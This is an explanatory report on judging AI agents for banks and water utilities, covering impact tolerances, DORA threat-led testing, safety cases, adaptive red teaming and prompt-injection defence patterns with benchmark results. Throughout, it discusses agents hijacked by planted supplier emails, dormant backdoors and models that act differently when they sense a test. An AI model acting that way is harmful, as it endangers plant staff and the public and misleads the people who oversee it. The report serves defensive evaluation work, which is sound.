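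A benchmark score contributes little to these steps. It estimates how often a system will be wrong, while the PRA tells firms to disregard the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. The tolerance depends on how long users can go without the service after a failure. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires resilience, but it applies to the AI system, whereas the PRA's rules apply to the whole service.

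Operational resilience also requires more than staying online. By the PRA's standard, a service that keeps running on unreliable data is outside its tolerance, and suspending it can sometimes do less harm than continuing it. An AI system that released wrong payments all afternoon would fail this standard even if no customer had to wait.

An impact tolerance limits how long a single disruption can last, but not how often disruptions happen. A payment service that stopped for an hour every day could stay within a two-hour tolerance all year. A bank therefore needs to know both the error rate and how long each error will take to fix.

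### More errors but less time lost

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI systems that decide which payments to release. Each wrong decision stops the payment service until staff have put things right. If a system makes $N$ decisions, gets a share $p$ of them wrong, and each error takes $r$ minutes to recover from, the service loses

$$T=N\,p\,r$$

minutes in total. With hypothetical figures for 1,000 decisions, the comparison looks like this.

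| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 99% | 96% |
| Errors | 10 | 40 |
| Recovery time per error | 300 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time lost | 3,000 minutes | 400 minutes |

System A scores better, but System B gives the more resilient service. If the bank's impact tolerance is two hours, System A breaches it ten times and System B never does. System A would have to recover in under 40 minutes to lose less time than System B.

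Recovery time includes noticing the error, finding the cause and restoring the service. System A's mistakes might be so plausible that nobody notices them for four hours, while System B might log every action and let staff undo it. Much of the difference could come from the bank's own tools and procedures. If the bank gave System A the same log and undo function, and recovery then took ten minutes, System A would lose only 100 minutes and be the better choice. The example therefore supports measuring recovery, but not preferring less accurate models.

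The calculation also assumes that the errors are separate. A faulty update or a planted instruction could cause all 40 of System B's errors in a row. If staff had to fix them one at a time, the service would be down for 400 minutes, which would breach the tolerance even though the error rate was still 4%. Some errors also do harm that can't be measured in minutes, such as an unrecoverable payment or an overdose of chlorine in drinking water.

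### How testers attack a bank while it is open

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to test their defences. *Digital operational resilience testing*, from the Austrian regulator FMA, gives examples of what a firm's general programme may contain, such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews and scenario-based tests. Firms that meet certain criteria, including the most important banks and the largest payment companies, must also undergo threat-led penetration testing. In these authorised attacks on a firm's computer systems, testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target that firm. DORA's Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval.

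The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how such a test runs:

1. An authority notifies the bank, which forms a small control team to manage the test in secret. The bank has six months to submit a document that sets out which critical functions the test will cover.
2. An outside intelligence firm studies the bank and its likely attackers, usually for about four weeks, and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three. One of them may involve a threat that doesn't exist yet.
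3. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks without the knowledge of the staff who defend them. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them past the obstacle so that they can try the later stages too.
4. The control team then tells the defenders about the test. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together and explore weaknesses they couldn't test earlier.
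5. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. For each shortcoming, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed remedy and who is responsible for it.

Unlike a static test, this kind of test examines the configuration that customers use and lets the attackers change their approach when something fails. It also covers the helpdesk employee who resets a password for a stranger and the manager who must decide whether to shut a system down. The regulation's preamble notes that even ordinary penetration tests often examine one system in isolation and miss how an attack would unfold across an organisation.

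The test is kept secret from the bank's defenders because they would probably be more alert than usual if they knew about it, and the result would overstate the bank's resilience. Evaluators of AI have a similar problem when a model behaves differently because something in its input suggests a test, but keeping the date from staff is not enough to solve it.

Live testing can crash systems or destroy data. The control team must assess these risks beforehand, and its head can suspend the attack if it threatens to disrupt critical services. Partly because of these risks, the EU limits the tests to firms where the benefit justifies the danger. Three scenarios every three years are also far too few to estimate how likely a breach is, and the bank may replace much of its software before the next test. The regulation doesn't require any scenario to involve AI, although a prompt injection against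 the bank's own agent would be an obvious one to include.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST, a comparable British scheme, to reflect attackers' changing abilities. The Bank will also include frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how firms and the wider sector would respond and restore services. In research by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of these models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

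### Running a plant with AI and without it

At a waterworks, a test attack on the live controls could hurt people, so testers have to approach them more gradually. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued jointly by nine agencies from seven countries in December 2025, sets out such an approach. It also advises caution about using language models in plants.

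The guidance recommends testing in stages. Operators start on equipment set aside for testing, where simple simulations let engineers try out changes quickly. As the system matures, they move to more realistic equipment that still isn't running the plant, including physical controllers connected to the simulation. They should connect the AI to the working plant for further testing only after enough of these earlier tests, though the agencies don't define how much testing is enough.

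For human oversight, the agencies distinguish between AI that advises and AI that controls equipment. A plant can put AI recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. If AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices it, so the agencies want safety limits or readings from a second sensor to prompt a person to intervene. They also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. A technician at the reservoir might catch the replayed readings that all 11 of Blakely's detectors missed.

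The approval study published with Claude Code's auto mode showed that people are not a dependable safeguard on their own. The guidance recognises part of this problem. It warns that frequent false alarms distract operators and advises comparing the expected number of false alarms with the number of real ones. But it describes the benefits of human oversight more confidently than that study would support.

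Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the plant falls back to ordinary automation or manual control. They should add the new ways the AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing it, to their existing emergency procedures. It also helps if the contract lets them switch off AI features themselves and the product can run without a constant internet connection.

A fallback can deteriorate while the AI is working well, because staff who rely on the AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Suppose the water utility sets a tolerance of two hours without pumping. When it first deploys the agent, staff need 30 minutes to notice a failure and 45 minutes to take over manually, so the interruption lasts 75 minutes. Two years later, several experienced operators have retired and nobody has practised taking over. Doing so now takes 150 minutes, so the interruption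 lasts three hours, but the agent's benchmark score has not changed. A more accurate agent might make this worse, since staff would step in less often.

The guidance also treats drift as something the plant has to watch for. The agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, raising an alarm when outputs leave a safe range, and keeping a record of a known good state that engineers can return to.

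The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing. They also leave open whether the tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for a plant. The guidance gives the water manager a good list of what to prepare, but it doesn't specify how quickly each part has to work, as an impact tolerance would.

### The system in use is often not the one that was tested

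The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, asked security chiefs in defence, energy, health care, finance and information technology what was going wrong as their organisations adopted AI. Each sector prepared a separate report, and AI tools then identified eight problems common to all five. According to Larry Clinton, the group's president, all five sectors reported that annual assessments and static certification can't keep up with systems that retrain, gain new tools and change their behaviour between reviews.

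The security chiefs also attributed most of the risk to things outside the model, such as its permissions, tools, data connections and monitoring. Clinton considers this fairly good news, because most of the controls extend work these organisations already do. The study has limits, since AI tools did the comparison and the group that produced it favours incentives over mandates. Its finding that all five sectors prefer incentives deserves more caution than its finding about certification, which anyone can check against a vendor's release notes.

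If a vendor updates its model every month and an assessor tests it once a year, the version that passed is in use for only one month in twelve. An agent with ten on/off settings has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible configurations, and the assessor probably tested only one or two. Many of the others will behave similarly, but the score doesn't show which ones won't.

Some of these changes can happen without any decision by the operator. A vendor that hosts the model can replace it overnight or change a default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode standard in Claude Code. The operator's own staff make other changes for sensible reasons. The water utility might test an agent that reads only alarms, find it useful and connect it to the mailbox for suppliers, which would let strangers send text to the same model.

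Safeguards are especially likely to differ between testing and use because they often make a product less convenient. The filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo, but the agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks. An operator who bought such a product for its perfect score might switch the filter off out of annoyance at the unfinished work, leaving the plant with something close to the undefended agent. Models can also be tested without safeguards they would have in use, as when the British and American institutes switched off models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum hacking ability.

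Recovery time also includes the time it takes to notice that a new version of a model is failing. If the model refuses a task, the operator knows at once to give the job to someone else, but a decline in the quality of its work may go unnoticed for days.

The PRA's method suits changing systems better than a yearly certificate does. The PRA expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often, and to update their maps after any significant change. It also accepts that rapid technological change may leave a firm temporarily unable to stay within a tolerance. But a bank can only retest after changes it knows about, so the method depends heavily on vendors announcing them.

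### When AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them

A system can excel at one task without making the service that uses it more resilient. Claude Mythos, for example, can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, but attackers can exploit each one until someone repairs it.

If AI finds $f$ flaws a month and the software's maintainers repair $r$, then after $t$ months the backlog has grown by

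$$(f-r)\,t$$

If maintainers receive 100 valid reports a month and can repair 40, they will have 720 unrepaired flaws after a year. A model that finds twice as many flaws would score higher on a benchmark for finding them, but it would leave the maintainers with 1,920 unrepaired.

Finding the flaws is still worthwhile. They existed before the model found them, and maintainers who know about them can fix the worst first. AI can also help write the repairs, but someone has to check that each one works, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install it. For the water utility, installing a repair might mean stopping a pump controller that has run continuously for years. Clinton reports that organisations with physical operations have the same difficulty during an attack, because isolating a compromised component often means interrupting the service.

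The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) argues that attackers are using AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond, and that operational resilience should therefore be a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its industry authors held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure operators, government and security companies.

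Updates meant to protect a system can disable it. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries.

The cause was an ordinary software error, not a cyberattack or a failure of an AI model. But if AI finds more flaws, operators will have more patches to install, and each one could go wrong. An operator can reduce this risk by trying each patch on a few machines first, but that leaves the other machines exposed for longer.

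### When many operators depend on the same suppliers

Organisations often get their patches, cloud services and AI models from the same few companies. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms about this dependence in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms. Wraight (2026) reports the same figure in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

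*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports, citing the Financial Times, that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves.

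Dependence on one supplier matters even if each system is reliable. Suppose ten banks each have an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, some bank has a failure about every ten days, and all ten will practically never fail together. If all ten depend on one supplier and fail whenever it does, the average number of failures is the same, but every bank is down on one day in a hundred. Customers then can't switch to another bank, and the engineers who could help are needed at all ten.

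A benchmark tests one system at a time, so the banks' scores would be identical in both cases. Public rankings may even increase the concentration by leading buyers to choose the same top-scoring model. In the prompt injection contest run by Gray Swan, many attacks worked on more than one model, so using different models doesn't fully remove the shared weakness.

A large supplier may still be better defended and fail less often than anything a small bank could run, and the PRA recognises that outsourcing can improve a firm's resilience. But even when using a large supplier is right for each bank, it can leave the sector more exposed to a single failure. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warns that AI developments are deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

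Regulators are starting to test for this. According to Business Quarter, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the authorities planned a December exercise in coordinating their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The PRA holds each firm responsible for staying within its tolerances even when a supplier causes the failure, but a small bank can't make a global cloud company change its plans. Clinton's study found a similar problem in all five sectors: smaller organisations have far less money and staff than the largest ones but face the same adversaries.

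*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), extends the argument to infrastructure as a whole. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. The consequences of failure could now be worse. According to the paper, a faulty model at a bank might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, while one that controls a utility could cut off power or water.

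They also point out that AI depends on critical infrastructure in turn, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. If the water utility and the data centre running its agent share a power grid, a blackout could leave staff without the agent just when they have the most alarms to sort through. The utility can discover this shared dependence by mapping its service, as the PRA requires banks to do, but not by testing the agent's diagnoses.

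Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to act soon because they expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. They argue that changing course may then be difficult and prohibitively expensive. In the British survey, 80% of the financial firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. A firm can depend on an agent that has very little autonomy, so the 2% figure doesn't show that there is still plenty of time. If a bank's agent prepares 10,000 payment checks a day and its remaining staff could do only 500 without it, the bank depends on the agent even if a person approves every check.

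## What evidence would justify putting an AI system into service?

An operator should find out how an AI agent could fail before depending on it. Industries that run dangerous machinery have faced this problem for decades, and their regulators don't settle it with a single score.

### What other industries ask for

Nuclear sites in Britain need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

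Aviation shows why testing alone can't justify putting a safety-critical system into service. Certification guidance for large airliners accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is expected at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule for trials without a failure, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours to show this. Authorities therefore examine how developers specified, wrote and checked the software, and designers add independent backups. Backups also suit AI systems, but authorities can't examine a language model in the same way, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements as engineers do with lines of ordinary code.

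The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan that lists future changes and how the maker will test each one. Changes within an approved plan don't need a new application.

The electricity sector has the closest equivalent to a drill for operating without the AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard EOP-008 requires organisations that direct the grid to have a plan for losing their main control centre, be able to switch to a backup within two hours, and test the plan every year.

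### A safety case for the water agent

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false. For the water utility, the claim might be that using the agent to advise operators at this plant for the next 12 months won't cause unsafe water or an interruption of more than two hours. The engineers then list the ways the claim could be false and provide evidence addressing each one. A benchmark score would support one small part of the case, that the agent's diagnoses are usually right.

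Suppose the danger is a planted email that leads to a damaged pump. Let $H$ be the event that someone hijacks the agent during the year, $M$ that an operator accepts the resulting proposal, and $F$ that the plant's interlock fails. An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action, such as running a pump dry, whoever orders it. Then

$$P(\text{damage})=P(H)\,P(M\mid H)\,P(F\mid H,M)$$

With hypothetical values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.001, the chance of damage is 1 in 10,000. If a hijacking were certain, the chance of damage would only double, to 2 in 10,000. But if the interlock failed one time in ten, the chance would rise to 1 in 100. The engineers would learn more by testing the interlock than by measuring the model's resistance to prompt injection more precisely.

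The values in the formula are conditional because operators may miss far more hostile proposals than honest mistakes. An attacker who can hijack the agent can also make it write a convincing proposal.

Writing a good safety case takes specialists months, and the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A reviewer who has no stake in the purchase and whose job is to argue that the system is unsafe offers some protection against this bias.

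### Adaptive red teaming with a stated budget

The result of adaptive red teaming means little unless the red-team report states how many people took part, how long they worked, how much computing power they had and what they knew about the design. If nobody broke the system, it could be very secure, or the testers could have had too little time. The report should also state which outcomes counted as success.

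Attack test results are more useful if they show how much effort each success took, rather than only the percentage of goals reached. Suppose four attackers spend 20 days on each of two products and have six goals, such as getting the agent to recommend stopping a healthy pump. They reach three goals with each product, so the attack success rate is 50% for both. But they reach all three by the second day with one product and none before the fifteenth day with the other. That longer delay would deter many criminals, though perhaps not a foreign government.

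At a hypothetical $2,000 a day, 80 days of work costs $160,000 per product. The result depends on who the attackers are. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, broke far more scenarios than people had. The result also applies only to the version tested. After an update, the utility can cheaply rerun the attacks that worked, but that is a static test, and the vendor may have blocked only those attacks.

### Public competitions, repeated

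A public competition attracts hundreds of attackers for the cost of the prizes. CAISI values such contests because people attack real models and defences, and it will use the attack strategies from Gray Swan's contest to improve its own measurements.

A contest measures how well models resist attack only at the time it is held. Results from different years are hard to compare because the attackers have improved and the models have changed. Organisers can make comparison easier by entering the same old, unchanged model in every round. Suppose attackers broke that model in 20% of scenarios last year and 40% this year, and broke a new model in 20% this year. The new model then looks much more resistant than the old one, even though the headline figure is still 20%.

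Competitions are best for comparing the models that products are built on. Contestants won't have seen a particular water utility's alarm screens, and it would be unwise for the utility to publish its network layout for a competition.

### Trials beside human operators

In a silent trial, the agent reads live alarms and writes its proposals to a log that the control room can't see. Engineers later compare the proposals with what the operators did. At a plant with 20 alarms a day, a 90-day trial would cover 1,800 alarms. If the agent is wrong 6% of the time, that would be enough to measure its error rate to within about one percentage point.

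The trial provides much less evidence about serious faults, because if the plant has six a year, 90 days will include only one or two. The engineers can add recordings of old faults, including some that predate the vendor's training data. They also have to judge proposals that nobody carried out, and should do this without knowing which ones came from the agent.

A silent trial can't show how people respond to the agent, but the utility can test this in a simulator by planting wrong proposals among the right ones. If operators catch 45 of 60, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. The utility should spread the planted errors thinly over months, because people in Anthropic's approval study stopped fewer dangerous commands after approving many harmless ones. Operators who know they are in a trial may still be more careful than usual. The test mainly takes up staff time,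 which a control room with two people on a shift may not have.

### Staged release

A staged release expands the agent's responsibilities in steps. The utility might let it advise on one pumping station, then on ten, and only later let it place orders for parts. For each step, the utility needs to specify which results justify moving to the next step and which require going back, and it needs a way to go back quickly.

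Staged deployment is better at limiting harm than at proving safety. If an agent takes 300 actions in the first stage without causing harm, its rate of harmful actions is probably below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still lead to almost 30 harmful actions if the next stage involved 3,000.

Staged deployment also provides better evidence about accidents than about attacks. A criminal has little reason to attack while the agent runs one pumping station if it will run forty next year, and a backdoor can stay inactive through every stage. Staging adds little expense, but it causes delay. Vendors can stage updates by sending each one to a few customers first, although those customers should know that they are bearing the risk for everyone else.

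### Drills without the agent, and with a hostile one

In the simplest drill, someone switches the agent off without warning and times how long the crew on shift takes to restore normal service. The utility should drill every crew, because one crew could take three hours even if the average is 75 minutes.

A harder drill assumes that the agent is hostile. In a simulator, an exercise leader takes over the agent's messages and uses real alarms and plausible reasons to try to persuade the crew to take a harmful action. The utility measures how long the crew takes to become suspicious, whether anyone checks a second source, and whether staff know how to disconnect the agent. The drill doesn't depend on how an attacker gets in, so it covers prompt injection, a backdoor and a dishonest employee at the vendor.

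Drills require overtime and carry a little operational risk, and a few a year provide too little data for a meaningful percentage. They also need people who still know how to do the work. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close. A utility that stops hiring trainee operators may pass its drills for ten years and then have no qualified operators left.

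### Designing for a model that will be hijacked

All of this evidence concerns how the agent and the people around it behave. Engineers can also assume that someone will eventually hijack the model, and design the system so that a hijacking does little damage.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that apply this rule with different degrees of strictness.

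| Pattern | How the water agent might use it | What a planted email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Turns an operator's request into one item from a fixed menu and never sees the result | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of steps before it opens any email | Change the content of a report that was already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each email and returns only "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Get itself filed wrongly |
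| Dual model | One model has tools and never reads emails; another reads them and has no tools | Corrupt a value that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | Writes a short program before any outside data arrives | Corrupt data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Drops the user's request before it writes the answer | A good deal, since this pattern protects against hostile users |

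All six also need ordinary security measures. The agent's account should have minimal permissions, such as permission to read the suppliers' mailbox but not send from it. Network restrictions can allow its computer to contact only the alarm database and the operator's screen, which would stop a hijacked agent from downloading a program or sending plans of the plant to a stranger. A one-way gateway, hardware that lets data out of the control network but not back in, would prevent the agent from reaching the pumps.

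The AI system should need a person's approval for actions that staff can't undo, such as a change to chlorine dosing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so the utility should keep approval requests rare.

None of this fully solves the water utility's problem, because its agent mainly gives advice. Even an agent with no permissions can recommend shutting down a healthy pump. The utility could use ordinary software to flag any proposal based only on an email, with no supporting sensor reading. An operator would then know to telephone the supplier before acting on it.

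### What the limits cost in usefulness

The best-known strict design is CaMeL, in which the model writes a program and separate software tracks where each piece of data came from before allowing an action. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list its published results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where no attack succeeded but the agent completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks. In their own runs, an undefended agent completed 83%. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL with the smaller GPT-4o mini also stopped every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks.

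In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared their own design with CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT by running AgentDojo's standard attack on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a utility's own computers. In Progent, the model writes a list of permitted actions. In IPIGuard and DRIFT, it commits to a plan before it reads outside data. In CapLite, ordinary code enforces rules that the model has no part in writing, and allows an action only if the user's request states whom or what the action will affect, such as the recipient or the amount.

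| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

The two most secure designs lost more than half of the useful work. Much of the loss came from weak models. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts, depending on the model, and most of CapLite's shortfall came from poor planning. Both designs would probably lose less with leading commercial models.

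An agent can also score zero for successful attacks in this kind of table by doing very little. DRIFT let through no attacks on four of the models, but mainly because those agents completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack.

CapLite's design is the reason no attacks succeeded, so a more cleverly written attack email shouldn't change that result. But the guarantee covers only the agent's actions. Xu and colleagues left out 20 test cases in which the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the agent's final answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against that. For an agent that advises a control room, a false sentence in the final answer is the main threat.

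Refusing an agent's risky data transfers mostly affects tasks that involve outside data. *Flowsh* (2026) tests a command line for agents that labels data as trusted or untrusted and asks for approval before a risky transfer. When the testers refused every request, completion of office-style tasks fell from 88.2% to 58.8%. The agent finished all 18 of the office-style runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Completion of a set of technical tasks fell less, from 67.8% to 61.8%. A cruder version of the system produced about 33 refused requests per completed technical task, compared with two for Flowsh, and an operator would be unlikely to read that many carefully.

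Better engineering can recover some of the loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of cooperating agents affects the loss, and found that a good balance between direct communication and isolation reduces it, but only up to a point.

Limits can also fail to deliver any security. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that work through a command line. Neither detectably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The result applies only to these adaptations of the two designs. A likely reason is that a command line can do so many things that any rule allowing its use removes most of the protection. A utility would do better to give its agent five narrow tools than a command line.

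### Scores, attacks or limits?

Defenders of benchmarks as a first screen point out that these tests are cheap and that other laboratories can repeat them. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks concentrates on transparency, validity and reproducibility. Red teaming is often hard to reproduce. Two good teams with the same budget may find different weaknesses, and Chouldechova and colleagues showed that many choices can make two attack success rates incomparable. If every purchase required an adaptive test, there might not be enough skilled testers, and vendors could look for lenient ones.

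Nasr and colleagues' experiments are the best argument for ignoring any security score that comes without an adaptive test. They broke defences whose original scores might have led a buyer to leave out other protections. Bhagwatkar and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but add attacks that adapt to the defence.

Others think that only limits on access can be relied on, and that red-teaming results depend mostly on how long the attackers looked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model.

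Strict limits rule out much of what people want agents for. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defences can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Diagnosing a fault from logs is one such task. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) adds that isolating even one important email could make a task impossible. Filters don't solve the problem, since the classifiers that paper tested did about as well as guessing when attacks misrepresented the situation instead of using suspicious wording.

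Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. Engineers should test the network to support the claim that the agent can't open a valve, and the model's scores are irrelevant to it. Access limits do very little to support the claim that the agent's advice stays sound when a supplier's email is hostile, and an adaptive test is the best evidence available. A benchmark is good enough for choosing which two of six products to try.

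Deployment should require an adaptive test wherever outsiders can write text that the agent reads and the agent's resulting actions or advice could cause harm that nothing else would stop. If interlocks and permissions would stop the harm, testing them is a better use of effort.

### The NIST programmes of 2026

American operators will eventually have more official guidance. In April 2026 NIST announced a profile that adapts its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The sectors include energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which describes the plan, sets no thresholds but covers predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system under strain loses functions gradually and visibly instead of all at once.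 The profile is also meant to account for old equipment and limited resources, and to help operators state their requirements in terms that suppliers can act on.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry standards, open protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. With reliable identities, the water utility could tell from its logs whether a person or the agent had issued a command. The initiative also plans security evaluations that buyers could use to compare products.

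*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026, draft) describes a four-stage method for building a test from an organisation's own goals. NIST (2026) has also started a voluntary service that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment to reduce the risk of contamination, but it doesn't test the agent a utility has installed. An earlier NIST pilot (2025) combined model tests, red teaming and field testing in one assessment, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

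Preparation for failures is less advanced. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists unfinished work, including sharing information about incidents and settling the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST is adopting in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

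### Utilities that can afford none of this

A town waterworks with twelve employees won't commission an 80-day attack. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with people from government, research and five infrastructure sectors, including water. They found that gaps in money, data and staff strongly affect whether operators can adopt AI and manage its risks. They recommend that operators help each other, for example by lending staff in an emergency or vetting products together. They also found that it is often unclear who in an organisation is responsible for AI risk. In a small utility, that responsibility will probably fall to whoever looks after the computers.

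Sharing works well for adaptive tests. If 200 utilities split the hypothetical $160,000, each pays $800. The test would apply to all of them only if they install the agent in the same way, so they should first agree on standard tools, permissions and network rules. The utilities or their association should choose the testers and own the results. The worst results may never appear when vendors can decide whether to take part, as they can in MITRE's evaluations.

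A standard configuration also makes it easier to reuse one attack on all 200, so they would need a quick way to warn each other and a way to switch the agent off everywhere.

In the United States, CISA would be the obvious agency to organise this. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the new federal task force doesn't include CISA, and that experts think this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators. The OT Cyber Coalition's 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include strengthening basic cybersecurity and helping operators use AI for defence.

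Some evidence has to come from the operator itself, such as a drill showing that its own crew can run the plant by hand. The drill costs a few hours of overtime, and the most useful limits on an AI agent are nearly free. A small utility can give the agent read-only access, keep it out of the suppliers' mailbox and leave it with no route to the controllers. A utility that can't do this can still use AI outside the control room to draft reports and maintenance schedules. According to Crichton and colleagues, a critical first step is to assess whether an organisation is ready for such systems at all.

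### The water manager's evidence

The regional utility is larger and can do most of this, sharing the red teaming with its neighbours. Before any testing starts, its manager should write down which results would stop the project, because once the utility has spent a year and a lot of money, people will find reasons to dismiss a bad result. The thresholds below are hypothetical and fit an agent that only advises.

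| The manager's question | Evidence that would answer it | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Which products are worth a trial? | Scores on a common test, with repeated runs and the same settings | The vendor won't disclose the version or the settings it tested |
| How often is the agent wrong about this plant's alarms? | A 90-day silent trial, plus recordings of past serious faults | It is wrong more than 10% of the time, or misses a past fault that endangered drinking water |
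| How many false warnings does it give? | The same trial, counted by shift | More than the night shift has time to check |
| Can a supplier's email steer it? | Adaptive red teaming of the installed configuration, with a stated budget | The attackers obtain harmful advice that no other safeguard would stop |
| What could it reach if someone hijacked it? | Testers log in with the agent's own accounts and try to get further | They find any route to a controller or the open internet |
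| Who could have altered what it learned from? | The vendor's data records, signed files and the contract | The vendor can't say where the fault records came from |
| Do operators catch its mistakes? | A simulator trial with planted wrong proposals | The lower end of the 95% interval is below the 80% that the safety case assumes |
| Can every crew work without it? | Unannounced drills with the agent switched off | Any crew takes more than two hours to restore pumping |
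| Would staff notice that it had turned hostile? | A simulator drill in which an exercise leader writes its messages | A crew carries out a harmful instruction without checking a second source |
| What happens when the vendor changes it? | Advance notice in the contract, reruns of saved tests and a practised return to the old version | The vendor can change the model without telling the utility |
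| Does the whole argument hold together? | An independent review of the safety case | The reviewer finds a serious hazard that only the agent's good behaviour prevents |

The operators who caught 45 of 60 planted errors would fail this test because the interval for their detection rate starts at 63%. The manager could leave the agent in silent mode while retraining them, redesigning the screen or running a longer trial. A route to a controller is easier to fix, because engineers can close it and test again within days.

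If the utility later lets the agent set pump speeds itself, no operator will review a hijacked agent's commands before they reach the equipment. In the safety case, $P(M\mid H)$ rises from 0.2 to 1, and the estimated chance of damage rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, assuming the interlock still fails only once in a thousand times. The engineers would need to test the interlock against commands that a person would never send, such as starting and stopping a pump forty times in an hour.
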